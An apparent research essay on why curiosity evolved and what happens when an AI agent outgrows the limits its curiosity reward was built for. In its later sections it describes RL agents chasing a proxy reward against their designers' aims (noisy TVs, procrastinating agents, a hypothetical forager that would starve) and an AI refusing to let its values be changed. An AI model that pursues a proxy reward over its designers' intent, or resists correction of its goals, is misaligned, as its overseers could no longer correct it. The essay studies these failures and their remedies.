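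But anyone who gives this reply has accepted much of the limited-planning hypothesis. If a viewer knows that the murder is fictional and still wants to know who did it, the desire comes from a mechanism that responds to signs of usefulness despite what the viewer knows, not from a considered estimate of the answer's worth. The experiments mainly count against the idea that all knowledge is equally rewarding. Evolution could have given us a desire for knowledge that grows when we see signs that we will need it, just as food tastes better when we are hungry.

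### Learning progress and the attraction of noise

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, gives learning a much more central place. In his theory, an intelligent agent tries to find ever shorter descriptions of what it has observed, and its curiosity reward is how much shorter a description has just become. Suppose an agent sees a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1. It needs 1,000 bits to store them individually, but perhaps 20 once it notices the pattern, so it gets a reward of 980. It would get no reward for a thousand coin tosses, because they have no pattern to find, or for seeing the alternating digits again, because it already knows their pattern.

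On this view, curiosity is part of what intelligence does, rather than a way to make up for poor planning, and a mind with excellent foresight would still want to find patterns. The theory also offers a simple explanation of why noise should be boring. According to *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, the theory predicts that people will leave a stimulus when they stop learning from it and go next to the one from which they expect to learn most.

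*Curiosity as filling, compressing, and reconfiguring knowledge networks* (2022) looked for signs of compression in how people explore Wikipedia. It treated topics as points in networks that grow as people add to their knowledge, and measured whether the networks became easier to compress. They did, but they also filled gaps and became more flexible, as two other theories of curiosity predict. These results don't show that people wanted any of the three, because a reader who simply followed links between related articles might produce them all.

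The most direct test of whether noise attracts people counts against learning progress as an explanation of curiosity, and against the hypothesis that evolution gave us an aversion to the unlearnable. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people navigate a maze of 58 images by clicking on one of three disks below each image. Participants had to find a goal five times, and knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. But only one goal could be reached, and its value varied between participants. A region of 50 images lay off the path to that goal, and most clicks there led to another of the 50 at random.

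People who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking for a better one. But they returned to the random region as much in the last rounds as in earlier ones, although they could have worked out that it would not lead them to a better goal. Some who had already found the 4-franc goal, and so had nothing better to find, also spent time there. Of four models, the one that best fitted the 57 participants' behaviour included a reward for reaching images they had seldom seen. It fitted better than a model with a reward for gaining information, which would have faded as they came to understand the region.

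The random region contained 50 different pictures, so it wasn't pure noise, and a preference for rarely seen pictures is not quite the same as a preference for unpredictable events. Exploring it also took nothing but time. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare it to scrolling through videos on social media, where something new always appears. Our ancestors had no such easy supply of novelty, so a defender of the limited-planning hypothesis could say that curiosity works badly in an unfamiliar environment. This may be true, but it lets a defender use the second prediction to explain away a failure of the third, by attributing people's avoidance of noise to an evolved aversion and their failure to avoid it to the wrong environment.

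*Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes a simpler task by the psychologists Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv in which choosing something new also meant a lower chance of reward. People could choose a familiar option that paid off half the time or a new option of a kind that had paid off only a fifth of the time. They chose the new option on more than 40% of trials.

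### Good news, savouring and showing off

Animals that seem to want information may only want signals that food is coming. A signal that always precedes food becomes a secondary reward. If a signal that no food is coming is dull rather than unpleasant, an animal gains something from an option that provides both signals and loses little. It would then come to prefer that option through ordinary learning, without any interest in knowledge.

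*To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence from several species. Pigeons fit this account quite well, because they do not seem to want a signal that announces only bad outcomes, though it would resolve as much uncertainty. Rats fit it less well, because they still preferred the informative option when no obvious signal announced the food. A related theory, based on people, is that early good news lets them savour what is coming. Both theories would explain why starlings lose interest when the signal arrives at the last moment, since there is no time left to enjoy it.

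If the preference comes from basic associative learning, other animals that learn this way should have it too. In *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (2025), Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues tested eight goldfish. Both options gave food half the time after a five-second wait, so the fish lost nothing by choosing the informative one. Each fish made more than 500 choices over 30 days, and on average they developed no preference. Yet they could tell the signals apart, since they swam away when the signal meant no food was coming. The researchers suggest that birds and mammals may have evolved a separate interest in reducing uncertainty.

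The experiment is weaker evidence against the good-news theory than this suggests. When the goldfish could choose directly between the signal for certain food and a signal for an even chance, they picked the certain one only 46% of the time. The theory predicts a preference for the informative option only if the good news is especially attractive. For these fish it apparently wasn't, so the theory would also predict that they have no preference. The evidence against it would be much stronger if goldfish clearly preferred the signal for certain food and still ignored the informative option.

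Curiosity might also serve social ends. People gain standing from knowing things, and gossip helps them choose allies. These benefits could well make some topics more interesting than others, and might explain part of the appeal of detective shows. But a starling seems unlikely to gain anything socially from learning ten seconds early that it will not be fed, so a social theory would need to treat human and animal curiosity as largely separate.

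### Which limit?

If evolution did build in a taste for knowledge, it is still unclear which weakness that taste made up for. The evidence that it was short planning comes mostly from simulations, and in those simulations the inverse-recency reward also helped an agent limited by poor eyesight and memory.

Psychologists often explain curiosity by a shortage of time. *The Curious U* compares several theories of why people are most curious about what they half know, and concludes that they share the idea that curiosity helps us divide limited time in a way that maximises knowledge. A person with unlimited time could study everything even if they planned poorly, so this limit is separate from limited planning. Curiosity may also have evolved partly because of ignorance that no amount of planning removes. An animal cannot know in advance which surroundings will suit its genes, but *Emotion, Motivation,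 Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* suggests that a liking for novelty leads animals into new surroundings, where their particular genes may do better than those of their rivals.

The maze experiment gives some evidence about whether poor models explain the participants' wandering. Afterwards, the participants drew a map of the images. Each link on the main path from the traps to the last image before the goal was drawn correctly by at least three-quarters of them, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. Failure to learn the way is therefore not a good explanation of their wandering, but a mistaken belief about where the better goals were likely to be could still explain it.

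Their preference for novelty also resembles one effect of the inverse-recency reward. *Novelty is not surprise* found that novelty-seeking explained people's exploration of an earlier maze better than several alternatives. It also points out that a novelty-seeker heads for rarely visited places even when it is sure how to reach them. The novelty-seeker isn't trying to learn what its actions do, and neither was the agent in the corridors with a visible worm, which had already learned the map. But the people in these mazes were looking for something and didn't know where it was. Going to rarely visited places is a sensible way to search, even for someone who plans well.

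An agent might not need a taste for novelty to explore. It can explore because it starts with high expectations, as the Q-learners with raised initial estimates did. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, the model that best fitted people's choices gave new pictures a higher starting value than familiar ones, and this bonus correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing rewards. In the 2025 maze, however, a reward for novelty fitted better than high starting values alone. The difference matters because experience corrects expectations that are too high, whereas a reward for novelty returns with each new thing.

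Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues give a reason to look beyond short planning in *Merits of Curiosity*. They simulated agents that explored many kinds of environment with six different curiosity rewards. The agents had no fixed planning depth and took into account discounted rewards any number of steps away. Yet combining rewards for novelty and for gaining information led to excellent results when the agents also had to collect food-like rewards. The agents were limited in a different way, because they, like other average-model planners, did not foresee what they would learn.

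This suggests a better version of the hypothesis, in which curiosity still makes up for poor planning. Animals' inability to foresee how knowledge will change their later choices may matter more than how few steps ahead they see. The animal in the valley could look years ahead and still undervalue the knowledge if it considered only a few of the situations in which it might use it. This version no longer depends on the results from the corridors, where the agent's only problem was that it could not plan far enough ahead.

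### Why are people so curious?

Humans plan further ahead than any other animal, and they also seem to be the most curious. If curiosity makes up for poor planning, we might expect them to be the least curious.

People may not be the most curious by every measure. In the gambling task, people gave up 17% of their expected winnings for useless information, and one monkey gave up 16%. All four monkeys' interest in information also rose more steeply with uncertainty than the average person's. Starlings gave up 60% or more of their food for information, while goldfish showed no interest in free information. If goldfish are the worst planners in this group and people the best, then the animals that give up the most for information fall somewhere between them in planning ability.

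That looks like the pattern the hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is not yet persuasive. The tasks differed in their rewards, their delays and how much subjects had to give up for information, and nobody measured planning in them. The starlings may have been following a crude foraging rule, and the goldfish may not have cared enough about good news. The simulations measure how much an agent gains from a curiosity reward, which may differ from how strongly it should want information. Experiments with coins and juice also provide little evidence about the curiosity that leads people to study dead languages or distant galaxies.

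People may be more curious than monkeys partly because their curiosity is more often instrumental. Someone who can plan for next year has reasons to learn things today that a monkey does not, so good planning should increase instrumental curiosity. People could then be more curious overall even if their terminal curiosity, the desire to learn for its own sake, were no stronger than a monkey's.

Defenders of the hypothesis can also reply that it concerns the gap between how far an animal can plan and how far it would need to. Suppose that an animal plans five steps ahead in a world where the most useful plans take eight, and that a person plans 50 steps ahead in a world where they take 500. The person plans ten times as far ahead but falls short by 450 steps, compared with the animal's three. Human environments do seem to offer more to learn, because people can combine facts, write them down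 and pass them on. Something one person discovers may prove useful to someone else decades later, and nobody can foresee most of these uses.

This is a reasonable reply, but it could make the hypothesis impossible to test. If a species' curiosity is the only evidence of how wide its gap is, the hypothesis will fit every species, curious or not. Gruaz and colleagues found that the best curiosity reward depended heavily on the environment and on what counted as success, so anyone who chooses the ancestral environment after seeing the results can explain nearly any kind of curiosity.

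To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the gap without looking at curiosity. They could estimate planning ability with puzzles that take a known number of steps, and estimate the need for planning from how long the benefits of exploring usually take to arrive in the wild. They could then compare species that live in similar environments but differ in how well they plan. Among the better planners, the limited-planning hypothesis predicts that willingness to give up rewards for useless information should fall as planning improves. An instrumental theory does not imply this, and neither does Schmidhuber's, which gives planning no special role. Comparing species with equal planning ability in different environments would be less useful, since every theory that links curiosity to the value of knowledge predicts more curiosity where there is more worth knowing.

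Comparing individual people would not show whether limited planning explains curiosity. If evolution made curiosity innate, someone who learns to plan better should stay curious, just as people with plenty of food still like sugar. Even giving people perfect foresight for an hour might leave their curiosity unchanged, whichever limit originally made it useful.

Even a hypothesis that passed these tests would leave open how curiosity evolved. In the simulations, researchers held the agent's planning fixed and searched for the reward that suited it best, but evolution could have changed both. It might have lengthened planning instead, given animals more optimistic expectations, or favoured novelty for some reason unconnected with planning and kept it because it did little harm. A simulation in which planning and reward evolved together, with larger brains needing more food, would show when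 curiosity is a more efficient solution than longer planning. To show that curiosity evolved this way in our ancestors, biologists would first need to find out whether it is heritable in wild animals and whether the more curious ones leave more offspring.

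## What happens when an agent outgrows the limits its curiosity was built for?

The agent may well stay curious and do less of what its designer wanted as a result. A designer gains nothing by making an unbounded agent curious, but that matters only when the designer is choosing the reward. An agent that already has a curiosity reward keeps pursuing it, and gets better at doing so as it becomes more capable.

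### A forager that no longer needs to search

The agent that could see the worm only when they shared a square did best with a reward of 0.147 for a meal and up to 0.989 for an action it had not taken recently. Suppose that agent gained perfect eyesight, a correct model and unlimited planning, but kept the same reward. Sorg and colleagues did not run this experiment, so the case is hypothetical and its figures are calculations.

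The fastest possible forager eats every 6.3 steps, which earns it 0.147/6.3, or about 0.023 per step. It also earns novelty reward, but it keeps repeating the same few moves, so this comes to about 0.937 per step, for a total of 0.960.

The agent could ignore the worm instead. There are nine squares and five actions, which makes 45 combinations, or 44 if it never eats. It can work through all 44 in a loop, so each action is 44 steps old when its turn comes round again, and the agent earns

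$$0.989 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{44}\right) = 0.967$$

per step. By this reward, starving is slightly better than eating as fast as possible. The best plan of all probably includes an occasional meal, because the worm then moves and familiar squares count as new situations.

The upgraded agent could work out that it would eat more with the objective reward. But it would judge the change by its current reward, which favours novelty, so it would have no reason to switch. Its designer would have to change the reward.

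Other curiosity rewards would cause less trouble here. A bonus of $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of tries, would soon shrink to almost nothing in such a small world, whereas an inverse-recency bonus keeps recovering.

### Agents that stop to watch television

Real agents have shown a similar problem, mostly because of what their reward measured and not because someone had upgraded them. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for reaching situations they predicted badly. In a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end, agents with this bonus usually learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without it never found the goal.

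The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal with enough training.

A perfect model of the television would not have helped. If the reward for an event of probability $p$ is $-\ln p$, a television that picks one of 30 channels at random gives a reward of $\ln 30$, or about 3.4, each time the agent changes the channel. A corridor that the agent has learned to predict gives no reward. An agent with a perfect model of its world would therefore get more reward from the television than from anything else in it.

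*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports an extreme case, in a grid where half the squares were pure noise. An agent rewarded for prediction error spent 11.2% of its early training in the half it could learn about. By step 15,000 that share had fallen to almost zero, and it never recovered. The harm can also be mild. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in a noisy room as a different kind of agent without one. But noise lowered its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

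These agents were all still learning, and a cleverer agent might lose interest in noise. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that whether it does depends on the reward. They consider what an agent would do if it maximised a curiosity reward exactly, with no failures of learning or planning.

One example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display, which shows random digits and colours with known odds. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark. The agent misses no information by inspecting, because it could generate equally good random digits by tossing coins. If it plays instead, it can wait as long as it likes and still not know whether the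 alarm will ring later.

Over 64 steps or more, an agent always chooses to play if its policy maximises a count-based novelty bonus, discounted surprise (whatever the discount factor), or its influence over what it will see next. More intelligence cannot correct this, since these agents already maximise their rewards. Some rewards for gaining information fail in other ways, but Viteri and colleagues prove that the undiscounted total of information gained always ranks better exploration higher, provided the agent considers only finitely many worlds and rules none of them out in advance.

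Even that reward might not serve a designer who wants something other than information. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes the curse of curiosity, in which an agent that tries to learn everything about its world may spend its whole life on facts that don't matter. In an example the paper borrows from the decision theorist Ronald Howard, if you are as likely to lose all your money on the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, news of either event contains the same amount of information.

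### When the bonus has done its job

The closest real parallel to the upgraded forager comes from the DoorKey world, where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal within 640 steps. Forbes and colleagues gave it a bonus of $\alpha/n$ on its $n$th visit to a square. The count started again in every episode, so the bonus never wore out. These are the results with $\alpha$ at 0.02 and a discount factor of 0.995, apparently from one training run per reward:

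| Reward | Training steps needed | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | Never learned | 635 |
| Goal and novelty bonus | 2.9 million | 60.5 |
| The same, with the bonus deducted at the end of the episode | 1.7 million | 51.8 |
| The same, with the bonus deducted ten steps later | 1.5 million | 37.1 |

The agent needed the bonus to learn the task, but once it had learned, the bonus made it delay reaching the goal. Waiting one step loses at most 1 − 0.995 = 0.005 of the reward for reaching the goal, while a second visit to the same square earns 0.01 and a third earns 0.0067. The agent therefore gains by standing still on a new square for two steps before moving on, which Forbes and colleagues call procrastinating.

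In the Cliff Walking world, the agent never needed curiosity. A plain Q-learner found the shortest safe path in about 500 episodes. With a standard novelty bonus, it took about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards and still settled on a longer path.

The simplest remedy is to reduce the curiosity bonus. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) found that a curiosity weight of 0.1 to 0.3 worked best for its agents, which work with both images and text. Lower weights were too weak to get the agents exploring, and a weight of 0.5 distracted them from the task.

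A designer can also fade the bonus out. One method, called PIES, multiplies it by a number that starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 before training ends. From then on the agent has only the objective reward, so in the long run the bonus cannot change which policy is best. But the designer has to guess when the agent will stop needing the bonus, and an agent like the original worm-hunter always needs it.

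Another remedy is to reward something that runs out by itself. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber's original curiosity reward of 1991 was the prediction error, which soon proved to have a problem with noise. The first solution was to reward the agent for reducing its errors instead. A television showing random channels then gives no reward once the agent has learned the odds, because its predictions stop improving.

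Deducting the bonus later, as in the table, is a form of potential-based shaping. *BAMDP Shaping* suggests a version for the television that uses the prediction error as the potential. The agent gains reward when it starts watching, because its error goes up. It earns nothing more while it keeps watching, and it loses about as much as it gained when it looks away.

These remedies work less well in harder worlds. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried fading and two kinds of deduction in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very few rewards. None did better than the plain novelty bonus, even though that bonus is known to make agents in this game take pointless risks near deadly skulls once they have used up the easy novelty.

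Their replacement, ADOPS, changes the curiosity bonus only when the bonus would alter which action is best. Suppose one action is worth 10 in objective reward and another 9, and curiosity adds 1 to the first and 3 to the second. The totals are 11 and 12, so the agent would choose the wrong action. ADOPS takes slightly more than 1 off the second action's bonus and leaves the rest alone. Agents did better in Montezuma's Revenge with this correction than with the plain bonus.

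This correction seems the most suitable remedy for an agent that outgrows its limits, since the agent can stay curious wherever curiosity does not conflict with the objective. But it depends on how accurately the agent estimates the objective reward each action leads to. An agent with bad estimates, like the one that kept returning to an empty corridor, would use those same estimates to decide when to overrule its curiosity.

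### Treating the reward as evidence

All these methods require the designer to write down the objective reward. An agent could instead try to work out what its designer wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent should treat its reward as evidence about the designer's aim, and interpret that reward in light of the world the designer chose it for.

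"Inverse Reward Design" addresses a different failure from the optimal reward problem, one in which the designer is limited and leaves something out by mistake. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it where there is only grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. Her reward doesn't account for lava, so a robot that follows the reward as written may drive straight through.

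Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in the reward that Alice wrote and $w$ the weights in the objective reward, which the robot does not know. Let $\phi(\xi)$ describe a path $\xi$, for instance by how many squares of each terrain it crosses. The inference assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in her test world $\tilde M$:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,w \cdot \phi(\xi) \;\middle|\; \xi \sim \pi(\tilde w, \tilde M)\,\right]\right)$$

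Here $\pi(\tilde w, \tilde M)$ is how Alice expects the robot to behave with the reward she wrote, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at choosing rewards. The robot then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M)\,P(w)$$

Suppose the robot starts out thinking that the true weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. No path in the test world crosses lava, so all three possibilities predict Alice's choice equally well, and each keeps its probability of one third. The robot has learned that Alice cares about grass, but it has learned nothing about whether she cares about lava.

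That uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava, since the average of −10, 0 and 10 is still 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst plausible reward, which gives lava a weight of −10.

They tested this in small grid worlds where 5% of the test squares were lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It also coped when two sensors that had always matched in training gave different readings, by heading for the target that both detected. The method still worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. It did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that first sorted every square into one of the familiar types. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of raw readings to match behaviour that did not depend on those readings in a simple way, and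 also estimate its uncertainty about that sum.

A cautious robot that avoids everything its designer did not consider will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought letting the robot ask its designer questions would solve this. Their method also had to solve a full planning problem during inference, and it assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum.

The same reasoning could apply to curiosity that an agent no longer needs, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not try this. The upgraded forager would have to work out why its designer had set its old rewards at 0.147 for meals and 0.989 for novelty. The choice makes sense if the designer wanted meals, because the old agent hardly ate at all when rewarded only for eating. A designer who wanted only novelty would have had little reason to reward meals.

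For this to work, the agent has to know how limited it used to be. In their experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the designer expected a nearly optimal robot. On that assumption, the large weight on novelty would suggest that the designer valued novelty itself. Even if the agent knew its earlier limits, it could not be sure what the designer wanted, because a designer who wanted both meals and novelty might have chosen the same weights.

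### Does intelligence bring a love of knowledge?

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a mind can investigate things in order to achieve its other goals, without valuing knowledge for its own sake. Some people expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to have that value, but the article says their reasoning rests on a false dilemma, in which a mind either values knowledge for its own sake or has no interest in finding things out, and so stays ignorant and fails at whatever it was trying to do.

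Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind can decide what to investigate without curiosity, even when nobody can calculate the benefits in advance. A curious person who digs up an odd patch of soil may find treasure that no calculation would have predicted, but a mind without curiosity can learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It can then always investigate strange noises, and investigate odd patches of soil when that takes little effort, without enjoying any of it. To such a mind, a pill that made it curious would be like a pill that gave people a thrill whenever they opened a car door.

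*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* distinguishes three meanings of "curiosity": something people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of useful behaviours. A capable mind needs the behaviours, but not necessarily the drive or the value.

The optimal reward framework supports this reply. An unbounded agent needs no curiosity reward, so the highest level of performance does not require terminal curiosity. The need for a curiosity reward should also shrink as an agent approaches that level, but the claim about intelligent minds requires curiosity to become harder to avoid. Some limits even make the opposite of curiosity useful. In Dark Room, the best reward kept the agent away from what it predicted badly.

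Every physical agent has finite memory and time, but a designer does not necessarily gain by making such an agent curious. In the corridor experiments, a planning depth of eight was enough to remove the whole benefit in a nine-square world. The benefit depends on how an agent's limits compare with the demands of its world. The real world is demanding, partly because an agent has to predict other minds as complex as its own, so some benefit could remain for any mind we can imagine.

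An intelligent agent might act as its own designer. Suppose an agent wants only meals but knows that it systematically undervalues exploring. If it can change its own reward, it might reasonably make itself curious, for the same reasons its designer would. This seems to me the best argument that intelligence could lead to a love of knowledge. But the agent would know that it might outgrow its new desire and be stuck with it, so it would do better to adopt a rule it can drop later, such as "look into anything odd if it takes less than an hour". It would need real curiosity only if it could not trust itself to follow the rule.

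The best-known general statement on the other side is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. The thesis allows for intelligent minds that love knowledge and ones that don't, so it contradicts the claim that *every* sufficiently intelligent mind values knowledge. But because it is a claim about which minds are possible, we can't use it to predict how common minds that value knowledge will be.

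What happens depends largely on how the agent was developed. One commenter on *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives by default, because a curiosity reward is an effective way to help weaker learners improve. A superintelligence could get the same benefits by planning, but a system has to become superintelligent first. Another commenter doubts that even weaker learners need the drive. Animals live short lives and each has to learn about the world from scratch, but artificial agents can copy what others have learned, so a population of them might explore well without any member being curious.

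It is unclear whether a system that acquires curiosity while it is weak would keep it. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI which started out curious might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. But the same essay argues that an AI which wanted only to make titanium cubes would refuse to start wanting happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By that logic, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to stop valuing it, and would give up its curiosity only if it saw it as a means to something else. The upgraded forager doesn't see its reward that way, so it would keep trying old actions in old squares instead of eating the worm.
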